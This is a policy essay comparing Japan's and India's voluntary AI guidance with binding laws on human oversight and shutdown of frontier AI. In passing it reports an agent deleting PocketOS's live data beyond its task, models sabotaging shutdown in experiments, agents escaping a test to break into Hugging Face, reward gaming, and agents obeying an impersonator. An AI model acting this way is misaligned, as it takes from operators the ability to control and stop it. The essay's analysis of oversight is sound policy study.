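# Whether voluntary guidance can secure human oversight of frontier AI

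## What human oversight and shutdown require, and how guidance differs from law

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and override what an AI system does. It includes shutdown capability, the practical ability to halt a system promptly and safely, whoever holds that ability. Governments disagree about how to secure oversight and shutdown capability from the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Japan and India have relied on guidance, which consists of official principles or recommendations that no one can punish a company for ignoring. The European Union and some US states have written binding duties that an authority or a court can enforce. This division is changing, as Japan's government outlined penalties for providers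 of advanced AI in November 2026.

Both groups want to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system does things its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop or correct. The problem is most serious with agents, AI systems that use tools to run code, delete files or send payments. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its servers and asks it to fix a bug in a test copy of its software. The agent hits a permissions error, finds a password that works elsewhere, and starts changing live servers that nobody asked it to touch.

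Something very close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which runs a software platform for rental businesses. Its head, Jer Crane, described the incident on X. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, which reported his account, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a credential mismatch and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to delete a storage volume that held live data. The OECD incident record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

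### Approving, monitoring, commanding

In 2019, an expert group writing for the European Commission named three approaches to oversight, and its terms are still used. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, which for an agent means approving each action before it runs. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system.

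An approval step would have put the deletion in front of someone at PocketOS, who would probably have refused it if they had read the request. But people asked to approve hundreds of harmless steps tend to stop reading. Monitoring would have achieved almost nothing, because no one can notice, understand and react in the nine seconds the deletion took. Command would have worked if the company had kept the agent away from anything connected to live data. But the agent used a connection it had come across, so restricting what an agent may touch only helps if the company knows what the agent can reach.

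The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats shutdown as narrower than oversight in one way, since a stop is the fail-safe for when ordinary supervision has already failed. It is also broader, because a machine can halt itself without a person and summon one afterwards. The word "safely" in the definition matters too. Operators cannot simply switch off a chemical plant, because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database poses a similar but milder problem, because its scheduled tasks and sent instructions must still be closed off one by one.

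### Who can stop a running system

A model by itself only produces text. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. People can stop that program as they would any other software, whatever the model outputs.

This is fortunate, because telling the model to stop is unreliable. Perez cites experiments in which some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Those set-ups were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios the rate of resistance was nearer 16%. Agents can also obey the wrong person. One shut itself down and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. So a dependable stop mechanism has to be outside the agent and check who is using it.

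Five parties hold some such control over the agent on the company's servers.

The user who set the task can end it quickly and without anyone's permission. But the user has to be watching, and instructions the agent has already issued may still run.

The business that deployed the agent can revoke its passwords, cut its access to tools, or shut down the server it runs on. These are the strongest controls in this example because the business owns what the agent is damaging. But an agent that loses one tool may retry or find another route, and a person or program can start it again elsewhere.

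The developer, which trained the model and usually hosts it, can refuse one customer's requests or withdraw the model from everyone, but it probably doesn't know that this particular agent has strayed. Unlike anyone downstream, the developer can also halt work on a model before release. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Perez, the company paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls but continued development. Anthropic had rolled back part of a model's training that February after finding that the model was gaming its reward signal, and told the public six months later.

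The cloud provider owns the machines and can turn them off, usually without knowing what is running on them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model, according to a California Assembly analysis. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found none in force anywhere that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity. Doing so might not stop the machines anyway, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

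Finally, the state can order one of the others to act. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and worldwide access returned only on July 1. The order took the models offline, but the government relied on export-control powers, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics of the security concern. In the same statement, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process. A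 bill introduced in Congress the next month would create a more direct power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, California's governor issued an executive order calling for an expert panel on new safety measures, including a kill switch, as Chen (2026) reported in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*.

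None of the five can stop everything alone. If the developer cuts off the model, the agent's program keeps running with its last instructions. If the company kills the program, the model stays available to whoever calls it next. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what an official would have to determine before ordering a shutdown: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The source of an incident can be hard to identify. When OpenAI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A shutdown at any point also cannot recall messages or payments that have already gone out.

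### Why a developer cannot recall open weights

Everything above about the developer assumes that it hosts the model. Many companies instead publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what developers can do when they host a model: monitor usage, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They can do none of these with a downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

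OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which also notes that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. In OpenAI's own test of practical biological know-how before the August 2025 release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

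If the stray agent runs on such a copy, the developer can't stop it, so a government order to the developer achieves nothing. Even SB 1047's "full shutdown" covered only copies under the developer's control. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the remaining control lies mainly with the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them. Businesses also benefit from running their own copies. They can switch them off without asking anyone, outside researchers can examine them, and a letter to the developer can't cut off access overnight, as one did for Anthropic's customers in June.

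### From principles to penalties

Official and private instruments on AI range from statements of aspiration to rules enforced by fines. Most of the examples in the table come from Perez's survey.

| Form | What happens to a company that ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare principle | Nothing | OECD AI Principles: people should be able to override, repair and safely decommission systems, as appropriate |
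| Guidance | No penalty, perhaps some embarrassment | US standards agency's risk framework: mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system |
| Voluntary commitment (a company's public promise to take a safety measure that no law requires) | It has broken its word | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024: companies undertake to hold back development or deployment |
| "Comply or explain" code | It has to publish its reasons | Corporate-governance codes for listed companies |
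| Duty with an indirect penalty | A fine if it then disobeys an official order | South Korea's AI framework act: the minister can order a company to end a violation |
| Duty with a direct penalty | A fine for the breach itself | California's SB 53: civil penalties for failing to report a critical safety incident |

Real instruments span more than one of these rows. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have placed a binding duty on developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident, but would not have required them to be able to. The California Assembly analysis calls this "a disclosure requirement only". It is fairly close in spirit to comply-or-explain.

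Indirect and direct penalties differ mostly in timing. If the company in the example never built a way to cut off its agent, a law that directly penalises this would already put it in breach. With an indirect penalty, an official must first learn of the gap, investigate and issue an order, and the company is penalised only if it refuses to comply. The fines can still be large. A provider that defies a European Commission demand to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Governments can also issue guidance while keeping a legal power to compel compliance in reserve.

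Binding law does not guarantee a working way to stop an AI system. Of the forty instruments Perez examined, only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those, from the EU (the stop function in Article 14 of its AI Act), South Korea and Vietnam, cover systems in operation. Voluntary arrangements, though, sometimes change what companies do. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest after a US government request that rested only on voluntary agreements. But the government had forced a rival to pull two models two weeks earlier, so it is hard to tell how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

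### When a requirement secures oversight

A requirement secures human oversight only if it is specific, it covers the relevant developers, outsiders can check compliance, noncompliance has consequences, and someone can order a halt in time. Both guidance and law can fail to meet these conditions.

Guidance can be as specific as "Be able to revoke every password an agent holds within a minute, and rehearse it monthly," rather than "Keep AI under human control," and a company could follow it without any statute. Coverage is a harder condition for any one country to meet. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not.

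Outside checking matters because companies usually judge their own compliance. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each signatory decides whether they are. The penalty for breaking a commitment could be a fine, though losing customers or a government contract might work as well. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", which would deter only a company that cares about its moral obligations.

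The PocketOS case mainly exposes a problem of timing. The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to fifteen days, so reporting may help prevent later accidents but could not have stopped this one. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported AI incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technical capacity in 126. Among agentic systems, legal authority was missing in only 5 cases and technical capacity in 30. This evidence is thin, since most of those 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. But it fits what happened at PocketOS, where the company had every right to stop its agent but no means of doing so within nine seconds. For agents, then, the authority to order a halt is of little use unless someone has already built the means to carry it out.

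## Japan's case for guidance without penalties

Japanese officials expected most companies to take reasonable care if the state set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. They thought the threat of fines would mainly scare careful companies away from AI. The government made this argument in two policy papers, in May 2024 and February 2025, and then based a statute on it.

### Why officials preferred guidance

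The government's AI Strategy Team wrote the earlier paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (roughly, "On how to approach AI regulation", 2024), in response to critics who doubted that companies would reduce the risks enough by themselves. The team wanted businesses to adopt AI because Japan's population is ageing and its workforce is shrinking. It expected legislation to lag behind the technology and worried that detailed rules of conduct would hinder innovation.

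Japan preferred setting goals to writing detailed rules. A detailed rule might require a person to approve every deletion an AI agent makes. A goal might be to keep the agent from destroying important data, which a company could meet with an approval step, tighter access, or backups the agent can't reach. If next year's agents delete thousands of temporary files an hour, requiring a person to approve each deletion would be unworkable, but the goal would still make sense.

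Officials call the wider method agile governance. A company analyses its risks, sets goals, designs and runs its systems, checks the results and starts again, while the government revises its guidance along the way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains the reasoning, which is that rigid rules made in advance soon go out of date in such a fast-moving field.

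The team thought the right approach depended on how much harm a company's AI could do and on whether the company develops AI or uses it. It thought regulation was best avoided for start-ups and researchers building low-risk systems, but that the government should consider supplementing the guidance with a law for developers of large foundation models. It favoured "co-regulation", in which a statute sets basic duties on risk and disclosure, and officials and companies work out the details together in a body such as Japan's AI safety institute. It also acknowledged that regulation might increase the use of AI by making people more confident about it.

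The team weighed this against the cost of compliance and the chance that companies would hold back. It also warned of regulatory capture, since officials who can't see inside a technology tend to depend on the companies they regulate. And it doubted that Japan could enforce rules on developers who operate online, whether in Japan or abroad. This last point supports guidance less than it seems to, because a developer that would ignore a Japanese fine could ignore Japanese advice even more easily.

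*中間とりまとめ* (2025) ("Interim report"), the February paper by the government's AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Research Group, is the fuller statement. The two bodies took evidence from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses, including Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese arm. The report accepts that rules with penalties are more likely to work, because a public body can force compliance. But it says that such rules can stunt the field they cover, and that they take time to write because a rule that limits people's rights has to be clear. It describes guidance as quicker to change and less damaging to innovation, though the government may then have to rely on companies' goodwill.

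The council's deciding argument was that new regulation may make Japanese companies hesitate more than they need to over research and new services. It wrote that companies in Japan are generally thought to be highly conscientious about obeying the law, and may become so anxious to comply that they hold back. Japan was already behind in using generative AI. The council cited figures showing that 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used it, against 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies surveyed, 46.8% in Japan used it at work, against 84.7% in the United States.

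The council concluded that the state should respect companies' initiative and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary effort to be enough.

The argument is serious because, if companies follow official advice almost as faithfully as law, penalties add little safety and discourage a good deal of useful activity. But it assumes both that companies will follow guidance and that it won't frighten them. The council offered no data on either point and presented the law-abiding character of Japanese firms as common knowledge. The claim also covers only Japanese firms, but according to the same report, foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan.

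In an international survey that the council reproduced, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. These results could support binding rules, since people who distrust a technology may avoid it. The council hoped that better transparency and government information would reassure the public.

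A table in the report matches the risks of AI with the laws that already deal with them. For example, deepfake fraud falls under the criminal code, and a malfunctioning self-driving car falls under vehicle safety and product liability law. The table lists "none" as the applicable law for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. The council recommended that ministries work through existing law first and consider new rules if a risk emerged that the existing framework couldn't handle. By its own account, loss of control was already outside that framework. The council could reasonably regard that risk as remote in early 2025, but the case for waiting gets weaker as AI agents get more capable.

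### What the AI Promotion Act obliges companies to do

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, the aim was to make Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI. Part of the Act took effect on June 4. According to the Cabinet Office, the Act took full effect on September 1, when the provisions creating a cabinet-level headquarters for AI policy came into force.

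Most of the 28 articles in Japan's AI Act tell the government what to do. Only Article 7 addresses companies in any substantial way, as One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI legislation") points out. Under that article, businesses that develop, provide or use AI are to "endeavor" to use it actively and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, in the Justice Ministry's unofficial English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025). The Act has no penalty for a business that refuses and no procedure for making it comply, so in practice Article 7 works much as guidance does, even though "must" sounds binding.

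Article 13 requires the national government to establish guidelines that follow international norms. It doesn't list what the guidelines should contain, and it doesn't mention human oversight or shutdown.

Article 16 comes closest to supervision. The government is to collect information on how people develop and use AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed citizens' rights, and consider what to do about them. On that basis it gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". The last phrase is broad, but Japanese officials need a specific legal basis to impose an obligation on a company, and Article 16 doesn't provide one. They can ask a developer how it would halt a runaway agent, but they can't order it to hand over its test results or take the model offline.

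The council wanted a law partly to give the government a legal basis for asking domestic and foreign companies for information. It also argued that stating a company's responsibilities in a statute has some disciplining effect even without a penalty. That is plausible for a company that cares about its standing with Japanese ministries, though most of the effect would then come from its relationship with the ministry.

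The Act also requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. It sets no deadline for this review, whereas Japan's privacy regulator reviews the personal data law every three years. The cabinet promised "active and constant" review of the whole framework in the AI plan it adopted in July 2026, and by November it was outlining penalties for providers of advanced AI.

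### What the guidelines ask for

The government issued its Article 13 guidelines on December 19, 2025, as the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). This short document addresses everyone from ministries to ordinary citizens and expressly covers overseas businesses. The communications and economy ministries give companies more detail in their joint *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which reached version 1.2 on March 31, 2026. It sets ten principles for all businesses and adds points for developers, for providers who build AI into products, and for business users.

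| Subject | Article 13 guideline | Common principles in the AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The scope and conditions of AI use "should be subject to a final decision made by a human" | Consider "timely human interventions" so that AI doesn't decide alone, and guard against people trusting it too readily |
| What an agent may reach | No rule on permissions; companies should work to prevent "unintended operations or malfunctions" | No rule on permissions; companies should check that the connections between systems needed for normal operation are sound |
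| Stopping a system | No request for a stop function; operators should plan for failures and early recovery | "Controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", with responses to danger settled in advance |

The line about a final human decision concerns where and on what terms people use AI, an approach the European Commission's experts called "human in command". A person does not have to approve what the AI then does, so the line is less strict than it sounds. A company whose managers decide to give an agent free access to its servers has arguably met it, because a human made that decision.

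The business guidelines from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its partner ministry are better on this point. They request human intervention under fairness, to prevent unfair results rather than runaway agents, but they also address automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, which is a known weakness of human approval. They suggest that anyone who approves an AI's judgement should first consider independently the reasons for approving it. A company that took this seriously would have to limit how many approvals it asked of one person, though the guidelines don't state this.

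The ministries define an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. The common principles do not specify which passwords an agent should hold, when its access should expire, or which actions are too destructive to leave to it. Under the principles, companies should keep logs of what the AI did, as far as is practical, which would help them reconstruct an incident like PocketOS's.

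Shutdown gets the least attention. The Article 13 guideline mentions it only as a security problem, where an attacker might make an AI system stop. That danger is real, but it is the opposite of an operator being unable to stop the system. The business guidelines come much closer with "controllability", which the ministries tie to the severity and likelihood of harm. They also ask developers to set requirements for minimising risks such as losing control of a robot linked to the AI. This wording would support a conscientious engineer who builds a tested stop function outside the agent, but also another who decides that a monitoring dashboard is enough.

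Officials chose this looseness deliberately. The headquarters declined to set a single standard of appropriateness, reasoning that each organisation should act according to its own role and the characteristics of its AI. The same text has to serve a hospital using a transcription tool and a company training a frontier model, and a strict shutdown requirement would make no sense for the hospital. The ministries put practical methods in a separate appendix, which the *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) describes as the "how". Working advice for companies on permissions and stopping is therefore in the appendix rather than the principles.

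Even so, the looseness makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has fallen short. In the main *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries stress that companies should pursue these efforts voluntarily, in proportion to the risk and to their own resources. A company can therefore answer almost any criticism by saying that it judged its measures proportionate. This matters a great deal because outsiders' disapproval is supposed to take the place of a fine.

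### How guidance is supposed to bite

Japan's approach relies on pressure from customers, officials, courts and investors. A hypothetical example helps show how far this pressure reaches. An American developer sells access to a frontier model over the internet and keeps a small sales office in Tokyo. Japanese companies run agents on the model. Some of those agents have proved hard to stop, and the developer won't say what it intends to do about the problem.

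Customers might punish a company that ignores the guidance. The ministries warn in the business guidelines that a company whose efforts society considers inadequate may suffer "opportunity losses" and find it hard to maintain the value of its business. The headquarters expects companies that explain their risk management openly to gain a competitive advantage. A Japanese bank would have strong reason to care about its reputation in Japan, because its depositors, business partners and future recruits are all there. The American developer probably earns most of its money elsewhere, and its Japanese customers may have no better alternative if the rival models are also foreign and no easier to stop.

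The government can try to increase that pressure by naming the company. In 2024 the AI Strategy Team noted calls for improvement orders and public naming in cases where people misuse AI. The Act does not explicitly provide for either, but the legal publisher Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reads Article 16 as allowing officials to publish the name of a business that violates its obligations. Naming works across borders without anyone's consent. A public finding by the Japanese government that a model's agents are hard to stop would get attention in other countries, where it might harm the developer more than in Japan. But officials would first have to establish the facts, and they would depend on incident reports from Japanese users and on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

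Much of the everyday pressure in Japan is less visible than this and comes through ministries' constant dealings with the industries they oversee. Ministries pass guidance down through trade bodies. In March 2026, for example, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked the Japan Hospital Association to circulate the Article 13 guideline to its members. A hospital will probably read such a notice carefully because the ministry also regulates it. The American developer has no comparable relationship with a Japanese ministry. The AI Strategy Council suggested approaching foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives, but a sales office in Tokyo doesn't decide how engineers in California build a stop function. The business guidelines' checklist and worksheet, which a company would use to check its own practice, exist only in Japanese.

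Public procurement gives the state more leverage, because a supplier that agrees to a condition in a contract is bound by it. The government adopted a guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025, and each ministry now has a chief AI officer. The council hoped such standards would encourage bidders to improve safety and that private buyers would copy them. If the state made a tested shutdown procedure a condition of sale, the American developer would have to supply one or lose the contract. Procurement is probably the best informal channel for influencing a foreign company. But its effect depends on how much the developer wants the business, and the seller may be a Japanese cloud reseller with no control over the underlying model. The council also wanted procurement rules to be easy enough for many companies to meet, which limits how demanding they can be.

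Directors' duties could give Japanese companies a legal reason to follow the guidelines. The ministries write that for executives "to fulfill their duties", it is important to deal with AI risks as part of business strategy, in line with the guidelines. Directors of a Japanese company owe it a duty of care, and shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. If an agent wrecked the company's systems, a board that had ignored well-known official guidance would have trouble justifying its conduct. But these duties don't apply to the board in California, whose duties come from the law of the place where the company is incorporated. The Tokyo subsidiary's directors are subject to Japanese law, but they don't run the laboratory.

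Victims can also sue for negligence. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look to official guidance for what a careful company would have done, so guidance that nobody can enforce directly can still help someone win damages. To make such decisions more predictable, the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability in the use of AI. The lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026) summarise it for businesses in *経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表* (a note on the guide's publication). The guide separates AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that people rely on in place of their own. One worked example, on an automated inspection system, covers the liability of both the firm that carries out the inspections and the company that developed the AI service.

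In principle, then, a Japanese company harmed by the American model could sue the developer. It would still have to show what the developer did wrong and that this caused the loss. The evidence might be on servers abroad, and a contract might limit the developer's liability. Guidance that asks for control "as necessary" gives the company little basis for showing that the developer fell short. The prospect of a claim may deter a developer that expects to be sued, but a claim comes only after the damage, so it offers little protection against an accident too large for anyone to compensate.

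Unlike the guidance, many of Japan's existing sector laws are binding. High-risk medical devices need the health minister's approval before sale, whether or not they contain AI. A self-driving car needs official confirmation that it meets safety standards. Foreign manufacturers must also follow these rules to sell in Japan. But the rules apply to the device or the car, and the developer of a general-purpose model inside it is usually only a supplier. The AI Strategy Team explained that in medicine, the doctor makes the final judgement and is responsible for it. This keeps a human in charge of the patient's treatment but puts no obligation on the company that trained the model. An AI agent for general office work that goes beyond its task and accesses live servers may not be covered by any sector law.

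### A mix of soft and hard law

Hiroki Habuka, a legal scholar at Kyoto University and former economy-ministry official, has defended Japan's approach by arguing that it was never purely voluntary. His 2023 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes non-binding general principles for AI alongside statutes that govern particular uses. For example, firms that trade securities at high speed by algorithm must register and manage their risks, and large online platforms must disclose the main factors behind their search rankings. On this view, judging Japan by its lack of one comprehensive AI law is misleading, because legislators act where a specific use creates a specific problem and rely on guidance for the rest until they understand it better.

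Japan's sector rules are a good answer to the charge that it leaves AI unregulated. Hospitals, carmakers and securities firms all face enforceable rules set by people who know their industries, and those rules may well protect the public better than a general AI statute written without those people's help. Guidance adds detail to the rules, and a company that ignores it takes a legal risk if something goes wrong.

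The argument is much weaker for frontier models, which are developed before they are put to any particular use. Whether a developer can withdraw a dangerous model, or tests how its agents respond to a stop command, is settled before a hospital or a bank becomes involved. Sector regulators see the effects of these decisions but have no authority over them. Binding law therefore covers little of this stage, and voluntary guidance depends on channels that work best on companies with Japanese customers, Japanese directors and a desire to stay on good terms with a ministry.

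Japan could keep its voluntary guidance and rely on other governments for enforcement. An American developer may already have duties under European or Californian law, and Japanese users benefit if it builds one set of safeguards for everyone. But Japan would have no say in what those safeguards cover, and it couldn't act if a foreign regulator missed a problem that showed up first in Japan.

The council saw part of this problem in 2025. It argued that any system imposing obligations should cover foreign companies as well as domestic ones, because otherwise only domestic companies would be at a disadvantage, and it wanted this stated clearly in the rules. The Article 13 guideline does include overseas businesses. But if Japanese companies follow it voluntarily and some foreign ones don't, the domestic companies are still at a disadvantage. The council also thought law belongs where the government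 can't expect voluntary effort, and the government can no longer expect it from a foreign frontier developer that declines to explain how it would stop its own agents.

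## India's case for voluntary measures first

India chose guidance about five months after Japan passed its AI Promotion Act, but without a statute and for mostly different reasons. On November 5, 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 public submissions. The committee recommended starting with voluntary measures, studying how they worked, and perhaps making some compulsory later. Within a year, the minister in charge said that AI's risks already justified a law.

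### The seven principles

The committee adapted its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Five of them would fit almost any country's AI policy: trust at every stage from developer to user, fairness to marginalised groups, clear responsibility for harm, explanations that users and regulators can follow, and systems that withstand shocks and use resources efficiently. The other two, "People First" and "Innovation over Restraint", matter most for oversight because they can conflict.

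Under People First, "humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems". The qualification is sensible, since nobody can approve every trade a high-speed trading program makes. But how much control is possible depends partly on how a company builds its system. A company that designs an agent to make thousands of decisions an hour can truthfully claim that no person could control each one.

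Innovation over Restraint means that, "all other things being equal", responsible innovation comes before caution. Read literally, this is only a tie-breaker, so a developer that knows its agents ignore stop commands can't use it to justify releasing them. But the evidence about frontier models is often unclear when the developer has to decide, and under a voluntary system it is usually the developer who judges whether other things are equal.

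### Existing statutes first

The committee wanted each sector's regulator to govern how people use AI and opposed regulating the underlying technology. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law, "given the current assessment of risks". Impersonating someone with a deepfake may already break the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent comes under the data protection act.

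The committee preferred narrow amendments where existing law falls short. Its best example is the statute against prenatal sex selection, which it wanted officials to review because an AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. This is a good way to regulate a known misuse, because officials can identify the statute, the gap and the people who would be harmed.

The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries" from liability for other people's unlawful content, and defines them broadly enough to include cyber cafes. The committee doubted that this immunity extends to many AI systems that generate content, and it asked for an amendment to settle who is responsible for what. The question was still open in mid-2026. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that when a member of parliament asked whether chatbots qualify, the government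 answered that it depends on the service and what the AI does.

Loss of control fits this method badly. The committee named it as one of six main categories of risk but left it out of an annex that matches harms to existing Indian statutes. The annex is only illustrative, so a statute may still apply. But the plan was to add law once someone had shown a gap, and the committee did not examine whether there was one here. It also advised regulators to prioritize "real and present harm" or threats to life and livelihood. Regulators following this advice would address deepfakes well before runaway agents, which had caused little visible damage in India.

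### How India's reasons differ from Japan's

Japanese officials worried that careful companies would hold back from using AI, while the Indian committee was more concerned with people AI hadn't reached. It expected wide adoption to raise productivity and create jobs, and pointed to multilingual voice services that bring people into the digital economy. Adoption was uneven in farming, education, healthcare and public services, so the committee recommended tax rebates, loans and subsidised computing for small businesses.

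This argument for light rules is stronger than Japan's in one respect, because a rule that delays a diagnostic tool in a district with few doctors may leave some patients without a diagnosis. But the argument applies to cheap, useful applications. It is a much weaker objection to asking a frontier developer to test its stop mechanism, because that test would hardly delay a crop-advice app.

The committee also cited "constraints on regulatory capacity" and the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies. It noted that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or manage the risks. Such a government might run a licensing system slowly or arbitrarily, and the committee told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. Yet its plan depends on "timely and consistent enforcement" of existing laws by many of the same officials, and someone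 still has to check whether companies keep their voluntary promises. Limited capacity therefore seems to be a better reason for imposing a few simple duties than for imposing none.

The last difference is India's reliance on models built abroad. In the foreword, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, complained that a few global players control most AI computing power, data and models. The committee listed geopolitical instability as a risk to the supply of AI, and the US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly that supply could be disrupted. India has responded by subsidising its own developers. By the committee's count, India was offering more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train models, at reduced rates. According to Nadkarni, the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models by July 2026.

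Heavy duties could burden these new developers, while the most capable systems would still be foreign and harder to regulate under Indian law. The committee addressed its advice to anyone "developing or deploying AI systems in India". It is unclear whether that includes an American company that trains a model in California and sells access to it online. Japan's guideline expressly covers overseas businesses.

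### What the guidelines say about control and halting

The committee addressed autonomous AI more directly than Japan's guideline does. It warned that agents might require governments to "rethink our current approaches to governance", and that AI systems might create covert ways to communicate with each other and cause a "disruptive loss of control". Its advice is spread over several parts of the document.

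| Subject | What the committee recommended | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in general | Humans should have final control "as far as possible" | Who decides what is possible |
| Autonomous agents | Monitoring standards, audit trails, and a human in the loop "at critical decision points" | Which decisions are critical |
| Systems too fast for a person to supervise | Consider "circuit breakers, automated checks, or system-level constraints" | What should trigger them, and who tests them |
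| Critical sectors especially | Regular monitoring and testing, with audit trails and reporting protocols | How often, and to what standard |
| Shutting down or withdrawing a model | No specific recommendation | Whether a developer must be able to do it |

The advice on fast systems is the most useful. The committee gave the example of high-speed algorithmic trading, where it thought direct human oversight was ineffective. A circuit breaker on a stock exchange halts trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. A company could do the same for an agent by putting a separate program between the agent and the servers. The program would cut the agent's access after, say, three deletions in a minute, or at the first attempt to delete a backup. At PocketOS, such a limit would have had to block the first destructive command, because one deletion did most of the harm.

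The committee used firmer language in its recommendations, where it advised the government to "require human oversight and other safeguards", especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure. But in the part of the document written for companies, it asked them to obey Indian law, prove that they do when an agency asks, adopt voluntary measures, handle complaints, publish transparency reports and explore technical ways to reduce risk. That list doesn't mention human oversight, circuit breakers or halting a system.

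Even the term "human in the loop" has two meanings. In the main text, it means that people can review or override an AI's output before it causes harm. The glossary defines it as involving human expertise, particularly in training and deployment, to improve "system performance & reliability". A company could meet the glossary definition by paying people to correct a model's answers during training, without giving anyone the ability to stop the model afterwards.

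### The bodies that would supervise

The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government, with a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and advise officials and companies. Regulators such as the central bank would continue to enforce the law in their own sectors.

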